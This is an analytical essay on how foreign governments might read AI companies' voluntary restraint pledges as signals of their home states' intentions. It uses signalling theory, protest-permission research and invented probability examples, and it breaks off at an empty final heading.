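# What AI companies' pledges of restraint reveal about their home governments' intentions

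## What does it mean for a company's pledge to speak for its government?

AI companies often promise publicly to limit or safeguard what they build or sell. They make these pledges voluntarily and in their own names. Foreign governments may still study the pledges for signs of what a company's home government intends, because that government has often promised them little.

At the White House on 29 September 2026, leaders of six American AI and chip companies signed an accord committing their companies to internal controls and outside audits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). On 4 November, a Chinese state research academy and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued a convention on self-discipline for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), according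 to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

Officials in Beijing could interpret the American accord in at least three ways, as could officials in Washington reading the Chinese convention. The pledge may reveal nothing about the other government's intentions, since companies make promises for commercial reasons. The other government may have used the companies to send a message it preferred not to send itself. Or it may have sent no message, but still revealed something about what it wants by letting the pledge stand.

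The home state is the government of the country where the pledging company is based, and the observer is a foreign government trying to infer the home state's intentions. A proxy signal is a private party's act from which an observer infers a government's intentions. An observer will care most about a champion firm, a leading company whose success the home state treats as a national interest, because officials have a reason to watch what such a firm gives away. A small start-up can promise almost anything without an official noticing.

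A company's pledge is weak evidence of its government's intentions. A brief on signalling from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of their home states. A company might promise restraint to win customers, keep its staff or head off a regulator. But observers may still connect the pledge to the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, noted that adversaries might believe Washington has close links with American AI companies even where few exist.

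### Signals, indices and who pays

A signal, in the broad sense, is anything a sender does to convey information that the receiver cannot check directly. Cheap talk is a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. A costly signal is an act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating.

How much a commitment reveals about a government's intentions depends less on its expense than on how much harder an insincere government would find it to carry out. Suppose one government wants limits on AI and another is secretly racing ahead. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors would do little harm to the first but could ruin the second's plans, so an observer learns a good deal from the offer. Spending a billion dollars on safety research costs both the same, so it doesn't help an observer tell them apart unless the sincere government has more to gain from being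 believed.

CSET emphasised the political, reputational or monetary consequences a sender faces if it backs down. Its brief sorts these costs into four kinds. A sender ties its hands by promising something before an audience that can punish a breach, as a company does when it publicly commits to testing its models. Sunk costs come at the start, like the money for a testing facility. Instalment costs recur, like the work of accounting for the chips in a data centre each year. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does next. CSET's examples include investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

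A firm that gives up a profitable product to keep a pledge loses money, but its government may lose nothing. The pledge can therefore be a costly signal of the firm's intentions but only cheap talk from the government. This is less true of a national champion, because a government that counts on the firm's success shares in the loss.

Even nonbinding statements can carry information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models bargaining in which making a threat carries no direct penalty but may cause a breach in relations that spreads to other issues. A state that cares little about the issue will not want to run that risk, so a threat is some evidence that the state making it does care. The argument applies less well to promises of restraint, because they usually don't provoke the rival and a government with aggressive plans has good reason to make them.

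Soothing promises are a form of reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one's intentions are less threatening than it fears. Diplomats have long used *confidence-building measures* for this purpose. The term dates from the Cold War and refers to steps that "address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states", according to a definition quoted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It presents the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team hosted with a laboratory at the University of California, so a company was already helping to design tools for relations between states. A company's own pledge differs from most of these tools because the home state can deny that the pledge was ever its own.

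The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an older distinction that fits company pledges well. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) separates signals, in a narrower sense of the word, from indices. Snyder's profile, *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals are statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap", while indices are behaviour that is too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder equated the pair with cheap talk and costly signals, but the match is rough because a sender chooses to send a costly signal, and many indices have no sender. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) draws a similar distinction for AI companies, between "natural" signals that organisations give off in the course of their business and "artificial" ones such as agreeing to an audit. The standard military example comes from arms policy, where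 Yarhi-Milo described a school of thought which holds that a state gives credible evidence of its intentions when it cuts its own forces unilaterally.

An observer can read a company pledge as a signal or as an index. Suppose a champion firm promises not to build AI for weapons. Read as a signal, the promise is a statement, possibly shaped by officials, and the observer has to decide whether to believe it. If the observer reads it as an index, the wording hardly matters, and the evidence is that the home state could have stopped the firm from making the promise but did not. If the generals were relying on that firm, one would expect them to object, and their silence is behaviour that nobody intended as a message to the observer.

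A weakness of the second reading is that officials in the home state can withhold their objections on purpose once they realise a rival is watching for them. Their silence is then one more message, and it takes little effort to send. Snyder credited Jervis with studying this manipulation of indices, and it is hard to see how an observer could rule it out for a government that knows foreigners are reading its companies' pledges.

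### How much of a hand the state had

Officials may have had no part in a company's pledge, or they may have signed it on the state's behalf. The cases in between can be ranked by how involved officials were.

| Rung | What officials of the home state do | A mark that outsiders can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | They learn of the pledge when everyone else does | Officials ask the firm in public what it has promised |
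| Tolerating | They know of the pledge and leave it alone | Officials decline to comment, and the firm keeps its licences and contracts |
| Encouraging | They urge firms to make promises and leave the wording to them | Ministers praise firms that have pledged, or name those that have not |
| Convening | They bring firms together to agree on a text | A public body hosts the talks or organises the drafting |
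| Instructing | They tell the industry to produce a pledge | An earlier policy document sets the pledge as a task |
| Openly adopting | They put the state's name to the pledge | A minister or head of government signs it |

Some cases fit more than one rung. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news outlet, named a national federation of internet associations as the organiser of the November convention and linked the text to a policy document on agents that calls for stronger industry self-discipline. The convention therefore shows signs of both convening and instructing. The American accord belongs on the top rung. "I signed it as president," Donald Trump said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Even so, the accord's four steps are for the companies to take, so Trump could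 sign it without making a promise of his own.

The lowest levels of government involvement, ignorance and tolerance, are the hardest to tell apart because the government is usually silent in both cases. The firm's size can help, since officials could easily miss a start-up's pledge but could hardly miss one from a national champion. Public evidence can also make the state's role look smaller or larger than it was. A ministry may have influenced a pledge through a private phone call that left no trace, or a minister may take credit for a pledge that the companies wrote without any help.

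CSET argued that matching messages from public and private leaders can make a commitment on AI more credible, which gives officials a reason to involve themselves more openly in companies' pledges. But a government that has hosted the talks or signed the text cannot easily say later that the companies acted alone. Its involvement shows how far officials stand behind a pledge, but not whether they want restraint, because a government that wants speed can also instruct its companies to promise restraint.

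### The firm's conduct, the state's preference and the state's future

An observer may want to know what the firm will do, what its home government prefers now, or what that government will do later. The answers to these questions can differ.

A firm that promises not to build AI for weapons may keep its word while the defence ministry buys the same capability from a competitor. Patell and Guest mention American military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With four suppliers, a government can lose one without changing its plans. Or officials may want restraint, but the firm may break its promise because a competitor is catching up. In either case, an observer would learn a lot about the firm from audits and leaks, but rather little about the state.

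An observer who treats a company's pledge as a proxy signal uses it to learn what the home state prefers now. In the simplest version, the observer tries to distinguish a restraint-preferring state, whose leaders want limits on powerful AI, from a speed-preferring state, whose leaders want their companies to press ahead. Many governments probably fit neither description cleanly. Their leaders might accept limits if the rival did too, but otherwise want full speed. An observer who sees such a government moving fast without an agreement still does not know how it would behave with one.

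In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies. He added that an actor may not know how it will act under given conditions. So even an observer who knew exactly what leaders want today could not be sure what they will do later, because the leaders themselves might predict it wrongly.

Patell and Guest gave two more reasons for caution. The first, which they call type shift, is that a state's "type", meaning its hidden preferences, can change when officials leave office or change their minds. Formal models of signalling usually assume that it stays fixed. The second, power shift, is that a country that behaves well while others can constrain it may behave differently once AI has made it far stronger than they are. A pledge from 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how a government would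 act with an overwhelming lead.

They also suggested, as a counterpoint, that a worried rival may only need confidence that restraint will last until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the rival has caught up. Present preferences are likely to be a fair guide over a year or two, with much the same people in office and no dramatic change in the balance of power, but a much weaker guide over a decade of fast progress in AI.

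### Why a government might leave the promising to companies

A government that wanted restraint could simply announce it. Officials might have several reasons to let companies go first.

A government can use a company's pledge to test a rival's response. If the rival answers with limits of its own, officials can follow with a government promise. If the rival speeds up to take advantage of the company's restraint, officials can say that the company acted alone, and they have lost only what the company gave up. The test works only when the rival suspects that the state is involved, so the government cannot hide its role completely.

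Domestic opposition is another reason a government may prefer to let a company's pledge speak for it. A chief executive can sign a pledge without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which a treaty needs in the United States. The pledge also looks like a business decision, so legislators who would denounce a concession to a foreign rival have less to attack.

Officials may also want to keep their options open. The American accord shows signs of this motive in the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted this line as leaving room for a tougher federal regime. That reading is fair, but the same loose wording would suit a government that never intends to legislate, so we cannot infer from it that the government wants restraint.

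A company's pledge is hard for a foreign observer to interpret when the government has no agreed position. The security services may want no limits on AI, the science ministry may want some, and the head of government may not have decided. Each can tolerate the pledge for a different reason. The state then has no preference yet for the observer to discover, and the pledge may last only until the government settles its internal disagreement.

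The pledge may be meant for American voters rather than foreign governments. The Associated Press described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' own fears about AI, at a time when data centres faced grassroots opposition from both parties. A rival government can still learn something from such a pledge, since politicians who worry about public fear of AI have a reason to want some limits. But that reason could quickly weaken if public opinion changes.

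## When does allowing a pledge tell an observer anything about the state?

A government's decision to leave a company's pledge alone reveals something only if the government could have stopped the pledge. The closest existing theory of this kind of permission is about street protests in China. Foreigners often struggle to judge how serious an authoritarian government is in a crisis, because its leaders won't lose an election if they back down. Jessica Chen Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that such leaders can instead show they are serious by letting people demonstrate against the foreign country. Foreigners learn something from this choice because the leaders could have prevented the protests and because protests are dangerous to the leaders themselves.

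Allowing an anti-foreign protest is dangerous because the crowd may turn on its own government, and because the government will find it harder to make concessions afterwards. Leaders who care little about a dispute would rather avoid both risks, so allowing a protest is evidence of resolve, meaning a willingness to hold out. Stopping a protest is evidence too, in this case of a willingness to cooperate. *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss's later book on how China managed nationalist protest between 1978 and 2012, treats repression as a credible signal of reassurance, because leaders who silence patriots give up political support at home for the sake of cooperation abroad.

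Weiss's 2013 article compares two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Beijing let students march on American diplomatic buildings, and protesters trapped the American ambassador in his embassy for days. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Beijing kept demonstrators off the streets and released the American crew after 11 days. Weiss found that China's handling of the protests affected what Americans believed about its resolve. The comparison fits the theory, but two crises aren't enough to isolate the effect of the protests. The embassy bombing was more serious than the collision, so American officials had reason to expect a harder line in 1999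 even without protests.

Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, turned the argument into a formal model. An autocrat shapes the news about a dispute, and citizens decide whether to protest. A larger crowd makes the foreign enemy more likely to back down, but it is also more likely to turn on the autocrat. Each extra protester adds less pressure on the enemy and more danger at home than the last, so beyond some size the autocrat wants the protest to stop growing, and sometimes wants no protest at all. Nationalist protests have turned against governments in practice. Hu Yaobang, the Chinese party leader, lost his post after the anti-Japanese protests of 1985 gave way to protests against the regime in 1986. Ayaz Mutallibov, the president of Azerbaijan, resigned in 1992 when crowds angry with Armenia turned on him.

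Krosin and Shaver assume that the enemy responds to the size of the crowd, so their model can't show whether foreigners really do. The survey evidence is mixed. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports an experiment that the political scientist Andrew Chubb ran in 11 countries in 2022, with 10,852 responses. People read about a clash between their country and China that both governments were handling in secret, and they estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. Then they read that Beijing had made the crisis public. Some read about an official threat, others about online warmongering or mass street protests. When they all answered again, 43% raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39% lowered it.

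News of street protests convinced people that China would not back down, as Weiss's theory predicts, but of the three kinds of news it did the least to convince them that China would escalate. Answers from Australia, New Zealand and South Korea suggested that many people there thought the protests released public anger and so made force less likely. Vietnamese respondents lowered their estimate of China's military resolve after reading about online warmongering. The Asia Society report suggests that they know from experience how well a Leninist party-state can manipulate online sentiment. If so, the state's control over online opinion made that opinion less convincing to them.

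The experiment had no control group that received no news, so the near-even split could have arisen because some respondents gave different numbers when asked twice. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, whereas the most important readers of a company's pledge are officials and their advisers. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed people closer to that audience, 799 international affairs experts who included former officials and policy advisers. A large majority thought Chinese public opinion would be a significant factor in a crisis with their country. So professionals pay attention to what Beijing permits, even if they disagree about what it means.

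A newer theory holds that permission can influence foreigners even when no crowd poses a danger. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb, 2026) reconstructs the 2012 standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that China took from the Philippines amid a wave of nationalist anger online. Chubb argues that the vivid anger drew attention to Beijing's threats, and that the state's visible management of it assured Manila that the threats were conditional and that China could calm things down if it got its way. If so, a company's pledge, which endangers nobody, could still matter by drawing attention to what the home state is already saying, though it would add little where the government has said nothing.

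### Why a pledge is cheaper to permit than a protest

Krosin and Shaver set two conditions for a leader's statement to become a costly signal: citizens must be able to punish the leader for backing down, and the foreign government must be able to see how they would do it. A company's pledge usually fails the first condition, since few citizens would punish their government because a private firm broke its word. A pledge also doesn't bring crowds into the capital. Weiss's mechanism therefore doesn't transfer in its original form, and a government can allow a pledge and lose nothing if it later collapses.

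How much a government can lose by allowing a pledge depends on what the company promises to give up. A speed-preferring state has no reason to stop its champion firm from promising to label AI-generated pictures, but it has a strong reason to stop the firm from promising to cap the size of its next model. An observer therefore learns little when the state allows the labeling pledge and much more when it allows the cap. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) derives a similar result about reassurance between states, that costly signals can work when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A government takes such a risk when it lets its champion firm fall behind foreign competitors.

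In Weiss's theory, a government can also reassure foreigners by breaking up a nationalist protest instead of allowing it, because doing so disappoints its own hawks. Tolerating a pledge reassures foreigners too, but it requires no action, and the hawks may not even notice. The closest equivalent to breaking up a protest would be forbidding the country's champion firm to release a dangerous model, or letting a pledge stand over the open objections of the generals. Those choices would lose the government support at home, so an observer should give them more weight than quiet tolerance.

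Showing resolve, which is what an anti-foreign protest mostly does, also differs from offering reassurance. Yoder (2026) argued in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is systematically harder. A resolved state loses nothing by making a public threat, because it intends to carry the threat out. A peaceful state usually can't reassure a rival without giving something up. If it cuts its forces, it becomes more vulnerable to third parties as well as to that rival. Peaceful states may therefore send only weak signals, which hostile states can easily copy.

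A government that prefers restraint might welcome a strict pledge from an AI company in principle, but nudge the company towards a modest one for fear that competitors in a third country would take the lead. A government that prefers speed could tolerate the modest pledge too. The observer would then see similar pledges under both governments, even though one of them wanted more restraint.

### What control adds and what it takes away

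A simple formula brings these considerations together. Let t be the type of home state, either restraint-preferring or speed-preferring. The chance that an observer sees a pledge from a state of type t is:

m(1 − k_t) + (1 − m)e_t

Here m is the chance that the firm wants to pledge on its own, k_t is the chance that the state blocks a pledge the firm wants, and e_t is the chance that the state induces a pledge the firm does not want. The left half of the formula covers pledges that a willing firm makes and the state allows. The right half covers pledges that the state induces an unwilling firm to make.

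The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pledge if the state prefers restraint, divided by its probability if the state prefers speed. A ratio of 2 means that a pledge is twice as probable when the state prefers restraint, and a ratio of 1 means that the pledge carries no information about the state. To update its belief, the observer converts the prior probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. A prior of 30% that the state prefers restraint gives odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

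If the state never blocks or induces pledges, the formula reduces to m for both types and the ratio is 1. An observer then learns what the firm wants but nothing about its government. The three cases below give the state more influence. They are invented, and their numbers do not describe any real country.

| | Loose control | Tight control | Tight control with bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm wants to pledge | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
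| Chance that a restraint-preferring state blocks it | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a speed-preferring state blocks it | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a restraint-preferring state induces an unwanted pledge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a speed-preferring state induces an unwanted pledge | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a pledge from a restraint-preferring state | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Chance of a pledge from a speed-preferring state | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
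| Likelihood ratio of a pledge | 1.08 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| Belief in restraint after a pledge (from 30%) | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| Belief in restraint after no pledge (from 30%) | 24% | 17% | 27% |

Under loose control, most firms want to pledge for their own reasons and officials rarely interfere. Pledges are common whatever the state prefers, so one more pledge raises the observer's belief only from 30% to 32%.

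Tight control makes the same event much more informative. The chance of a pledge is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68 if the state prefers restraint and 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.34 if it prefers speed. A pledge therefore doubles the odds that the state prefers restraint, from 0.43 to 0.86. This raises the observer's belief in that preference to 46%, so the observer still thinks a preference for speed is slightly more likely.

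In the last case, the speed-preferring state has the same power over its companies but uses it to look restrained. It blocks fewer pledges and induces more. The ratio falls to 1.10, and the observer learns about as little as under loose control. So control makes permission informative, but it also lets a state induce pledges for show. An observer who knows only that a government tightly controls its companies can't tell whether the middle or the right-hand column applies.

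If the speed-preferring state bluffed more, inducing unwanted pledges 60% of the time instead of 50%, both types of state would produce pledges with probability 0.68 and the ratio would be exactly 1. If it bluffed more than that, a pledge would be evidence that the state prefers speed. Krosin and Shaver found a similar limit in their model of protest, where media that are too biased can't persuade citizens to take part because the news depends too little on the truth.

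It helps the observer to know what the firm wanted. Suppose that, under tight control without bluffing, the observer is sure the firm wanted to pledge, perhaps because its founders had argued for limits for years. Then only the chance of blocking matters. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.4, or about 2.4, and belief rises to 50%. If the observer is sure that officials extracted the pledge from a reluctant firm, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.7, and belief rises only to 42%. In this example, tolerating a pledge is better evidence of restraint than ordering one. With bluffing, the two figures fall to 34% and 30%, so the tolerated pledge is still weak evidence of restraint, but the ordered one is no evidence at all. These results depend on the invented numbers, but they suggest that more visible official involvement does not always make a pledge better evidence of what officials want.

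The formula also assumes that the firm's own wishes don't depend on what the state prefers, which is doubtful because companies watch their governments closely. A firm may pledge early because it expects strict laws and hopes to shape them, or never raise the idea because it sells to an impatient defence ministry. Suppose that in the loose-control case the chance of wanting to pledge is 0.8 under a restraint-preferring state but 0.6 under a speed-preferring one. The ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.38, and the observer's belief that the state prefers restraint rises to 37% after a pledge. A government that gives no orders may thus reveal its preferences through what companies expect of it. If the companies are wrong, the observer will make the same mistake.

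### Why a rising state may want to look restrained

How much an observer should worry about bluffing depends on what the home state gains from it. Yoder set out conditions under which one state has reason to reassure another. The second state must be unsure of the first state's goals and able to protect itself in ways that hurt the first. The first state's goals must also not be so hostile that it would rather pursue them at once. In AI, the observer might protect itself by restricting exports of advanced chips or speeding up its own programme. A government that fears such measures can benefit from looking restrained whether or not it is.

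A state whose power is growing has the strongest reason to hide hostile aims. While it is weak, other states can punish it for showing them, which may slow its rise. If it cooperates now, it can pursue those aims later from a stronger position. A rising state with hostile goals therefore behaves much like a rising state with friendly ones. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had not yet done much to challenge the American-led order. Some observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing. The United States could not tell whether China's aims were hostile, so it hedged.

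For company pledges, this means a rising state that prefers speed has reason to move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. A few pledges from its companies are a small concession if they delay foreign controls for a year or two while the state catches up. It is harder to say which states are rising in AI. A country that is behind but gaining fits the description, but so does a leader that expects its advantage to widen, as in the power shift that Patell and Guest described.

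The incentive to reassure a rival weakens once the rival has made up its mind. Yoder argued that as China's rise slowed and Americans came to see the two countries' goals as incompatible, Beijing moved from playing down its claims over Taiwan and the South China Sea to stressing its willingness to fight for them. A government that no longer hopes to reassure a rival has less use for a pledge of restraint as a message to that rival, though it may still want one for its own citizens or for third countries.

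A rising state can also mislead an observer about which issue lies behind its conduct. States that want to reassure have reason to play down any hostile goals on the issues that matter most to the observer. Yoder cites Nazi Germany, which presented its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. A company's pledge could cause similar confusion without any deceit. A government might sincerely want limits on chatbots that upset children or spread rumours, and permit a pledge about them, while developing military AI at speed. An observer that cares mainly about weapons should ask whether the pledge covers anything a speed-preferring state would need for them.

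Observers can make bluffing less attractive. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder modelled a declining state that adopts limited containment short of war, and found that this reduces the rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals of cooperation. A hostile state gains less by pretending if it will face some opposition whatever it does. An observer could apply the idea by keeping certain chip controls in place regardless of what foreign companies promise. Any pledges that still appeared would then be somewhat better evidence of their governments' intentions. However, a state that prefers restraint would face the controls too and might resent them.

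Relaxing a constraint can also lead hostile states to reveal themselves. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) showed that a declining state that withdraws from a region can induce a hostile rising state to try to change the order there. If the rising state keeps cooperating, its cooperation is more credible. For AI, the observer might lift one restriction and watch whether the other country's companies keep their promises once they have the means to break them. The test is risky because the observer can't take back a capability that the rival has gained. Both models concern states' own actions, whereas a home state could blame its companies if they failed the test.

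### What a missing pledge implies

If a pledge raises the observer's belief that a state wants restraint, the absence of one must lower it. Under tight control without bluffing, a restraint-preferring state has a 0.32 chance of producing no pledge, against 0.66 for a speed-preferring state. The ratio is about 0.48, so the observer's belief falls from 30% to 17%. With bluffing it falls only to 27%, because a missing pledge is weak evidence when both types usually produce one for their own reasons.

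Under loose control, a pledge raises the observer's belief by only two points, but a missing pledge lowers it by six, to 24%. About four in five companies in this example pledge, so the observer expects a pledge and is more surprised by its absence. When nearly every firm in an industry has signed something, an observer should therefore pay more attention to the firms that haven't.

A pledge may be absent because officials blocked it, or because the firm never wanted one and officials did not press. In the tight-control case without bluffing, an observer who learned that officials had blocked a pledge would cut its belief that the state prefers restraint from 30% to about 3%, because a speed-preferring state is 12 times as likely to block one. If the observer learned instead that the firm had no interest and officials had not pressed it, that belief would fall only to 23%. A reliable leak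 about a pledge that officials quietly blocked could therefore be more informative than any number of published promises. The reason for the block also matters, because a restraint-preferring government might block a weak pledge while it prepares a strict law, to keep companies from claiming that they have already solved the problem.

A government's refusal to allow a pledge can also reflect a narrow dispute. In the late 19th century, the United States clashed with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to Americans than to the British. Yoder noted that these clashes were a poor guide to American intentions on the wider issues Britain cared about most, where the two countries' goals turned out to be largely compatible. Similarly, a government that stops its companies from making promises about domestic surveillance might still welcome limits on the most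 powerful models.

An observer also has to decide when a pledge was due. A company that has said nothing may be about to sign, or nobody may have asked it to. Its silence is stronger evidence about the state if comparable firms made pledges and it had a chance to join them. But if foreign governments begin to punish such silence, states that prefer speed will learn to make sure their companies sign, and observers will then learn much less about a state from whether its companies have signed.

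## How does deniability change what the signal is worth?

When a company promises restraint, its government can later deny that the pledge was its own. This deniability makes the pledge safer for the government to support, but it also gives foreign observers a reason to ignore it. How much they can learn from the pledge depends on attribution, which is how far an audience holds the government answerable for it.

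The usual case against deniable signals rests on a theory of how leaders make their signals costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two of the four kinds of cost that CSET later applied to AI: tied hands, which rely on a domestic audience to punish leaders for backing down, and sunk costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders who use either method never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of tied hands in the 1950s, when the United States needed to convince others that it would fight for distant interests.

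Both methods work because the leader who sends the message also bears the losses that come with it. A government that sends its message through a company can leave those losses to the company.

### Which costs still fall on the state

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four mechanisms by when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does afterwards. Deniability weakens some of them much more than others.

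| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | What remains when a company makes the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | The state's share shrinks as attribution falls |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | The company pays, unless the state visibly funds it |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | The same, and the state can quietly stop paying |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes | Much of the effect, if the state invests in something that pays off only under restraint |

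Deniability weakens tied-hands signals most, because the government loses nothing from a company's breach unless people blame the government too. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites Anne Sartori's argument that a state's threats are credible partly because the state needs its reputation for later bargaining. But when a company makes the promise, only the company's reputation is clearly at risk.

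A government can still sink costs behind a company's pledge, for instance by compensating a champion firm for a model it agreed not to release. Officials cannot get that money back by denying any part in the pledge. But the observer has to know who paid, and a government that publishes the payment gives up much of its deniability. A government that pays in yearly instalments can also stop. Quek noted that a sender may have to tie its hands to make future payments believable, which a deniable sponsor has avoided doing.

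Signals with reducible costs, meaning upfront costs that a government can later recover, lose the least value when the government can deny sending them. A government could train inspectors and set up a licensing office for very large models without mentioning the company's pledge. It would recover the expense only if limits on such models came into force, so the spending suggests that it expects them. The spending is weaker evidence if the inspectors would be just as useful for testing the government's own military systems.

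Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to follow through, from 0 to 6. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at low cost and 4.95 at high cost. With the other three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. A high cost clearly made the threat more convincing when it was sunk or tied the country's hands, but the evidence for instalments was weaker.

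If officials read signals as the participants in Quek's study did, a government gains little by putting a small amount of money behind a pledge unless it would get the money back by keeping its promise. But the participants were ordinary Americans judging threats, and Quek told them exactly what the sender had paid. Observers of a company's pledge usually have to guess the amount.

### An example with partial blame

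Deniability varies in degree, and an invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the observer's trust is worth 2 to the home state. If the company breaks the pledge and people blame the state, the state loses 10. People notice half of all breaches. Let a (for attribution) be the chance that they blame the state for a breach they notice.

A speed-preferring state intends the company to break the pledge. If it sponsors the pledge anyway, it gains on average:

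2 − 0.5 × a × 10 = 2 − 5a

This is negative when attribution exceeds 0.4, so above that level the state is better off without the pledge.

A restraint-preferring state wants the company to keep its word but cannot fully control it. Suppose the company breaks the pledge on its own half the time. The state then gains:

2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × a × 10 = 2 − 2.5a

This state will sponsor the pledge as long as attribution is below 0.8.

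| Attribution | Gain to a speed-preferring state | Gain to a restraint-preferring state | Who sponsors the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | Both |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0.5 | Only the restraint-preferring state |
| 1 | −3 | −0.5 | Neither |

Partial deniability can make a pledge informative. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the observer can infer from a sponsored pledge that the home state prefers restraint. With full deniability, both kinds of state sponsor pledges, and with no deniability, neither kind does, so the observer learns nothing in either case.

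The result depends on the company being unreliable. If it broke its word less than 40% of the time, a restraint-preferring state would sponsor the pledge even with full attribution. Partial deniability is therefore better than open ownership only for a government that has real trouble controlling its companies. If a government can easily hold its companies to a promise but still insists on deniability, the observer has reason to be suspicious.

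The table also treats the observer's trust as a fixed prize, but an observer who knows that both kinds of state sponsor pledges will trust a pledge less. Suppose the prize is 2 multiplied by the observer's belief that the state prefers restraint, that this belief starts at 30%, and that the observer takes any state without a pledge to prefer speed. At an attribution of 0.2, a speed-preferring state expects to lose 1 by sponsoring a pledge, so it breaks even if the observer's belief after seeing the pledge is 50%. In equilibrium, about 43% of speed-preferring states sponsor one, which keeps the belief at 50%. At an attribution of 0.12 or less, all of them do, and the belief stays at 30%. The information in a pledge therefore fades gradually as attribution falls below 0.4.

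### What breaks the result

The example assumes that both kinds of state value the observer's trust equally. Yoder's work on rising powers suggests they may not, since a state with hostile aims may badly need time to catch up. If trust is worth 4 to the speed-preferring state and still 2 to the restraint-preferring state, only an attribution above 0.8 deters the first. At that level the second is deterred too, so no level of attribution separates them.

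People also have to notice breaches. If they notice fewer than one in five, even putting the full blame on the state won't deter one that prefers speed. A promise about products on sale is easier to check than one about what a company trains inside its own data centres. And if a company promises only what it was going to do anyway, there will be no breach to blame on the state.

A more serious difficulty is that governments can lower attribution after the fact. Suppose attribution appears to be 0.6 when the company makes the pledge, but the government expects a firm denial to cut it to 0.3. A state that prefers speed then expects to gain 0.5 and sponsors the pledge, because it bases its decision on how much blame would remain after its denial.

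Denials can work even when they are hard to believe. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) reports a survey experiment with 954 Americans. Participants read a fictional report in which independent observers said that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two American oil tankers. In some versions Iran admitted the attack, and in others it denied responsibility. The denial reduced participants' preference for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale and made them less certain that Iran was responsible. When the report named Qatar instead, which is on better terms with the United States, the effect on escalation was about 50% larger.

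A third version gave much stronger evidence against Iran, including satellite images and intelligence from other governments. The denial's effect on escalation fell to less than a quarter of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. Yet people who read the denial were still less certain that Iran was responsible. Denials also reduced their concern that the United States would damage its reputation by failing to respond. Bloch and McManus suggested that people take a denial to mean that the attacker did not intend a challenge. A government that denies its part in a broken pledge might therefore receive less blame and a milder penalty.

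The participants were members of the public reacting to an attack. Bloch and McManus expected officials to be less uncertain because they have more information. Even so, an observer who wants to attribute responsibility with confidence should collect evidence of the government's role before anything goes wrong.

People can also blame a government without direct evidence, just because it benefited. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) call this strategic inference and argue that governments can counter it with a public action that offers another explanation. A company that broke an AI pledge could easily provide such an explanation by announcing that a competitor's new model had forced it to respond, and this might be true.

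### How deniable messages can still inform

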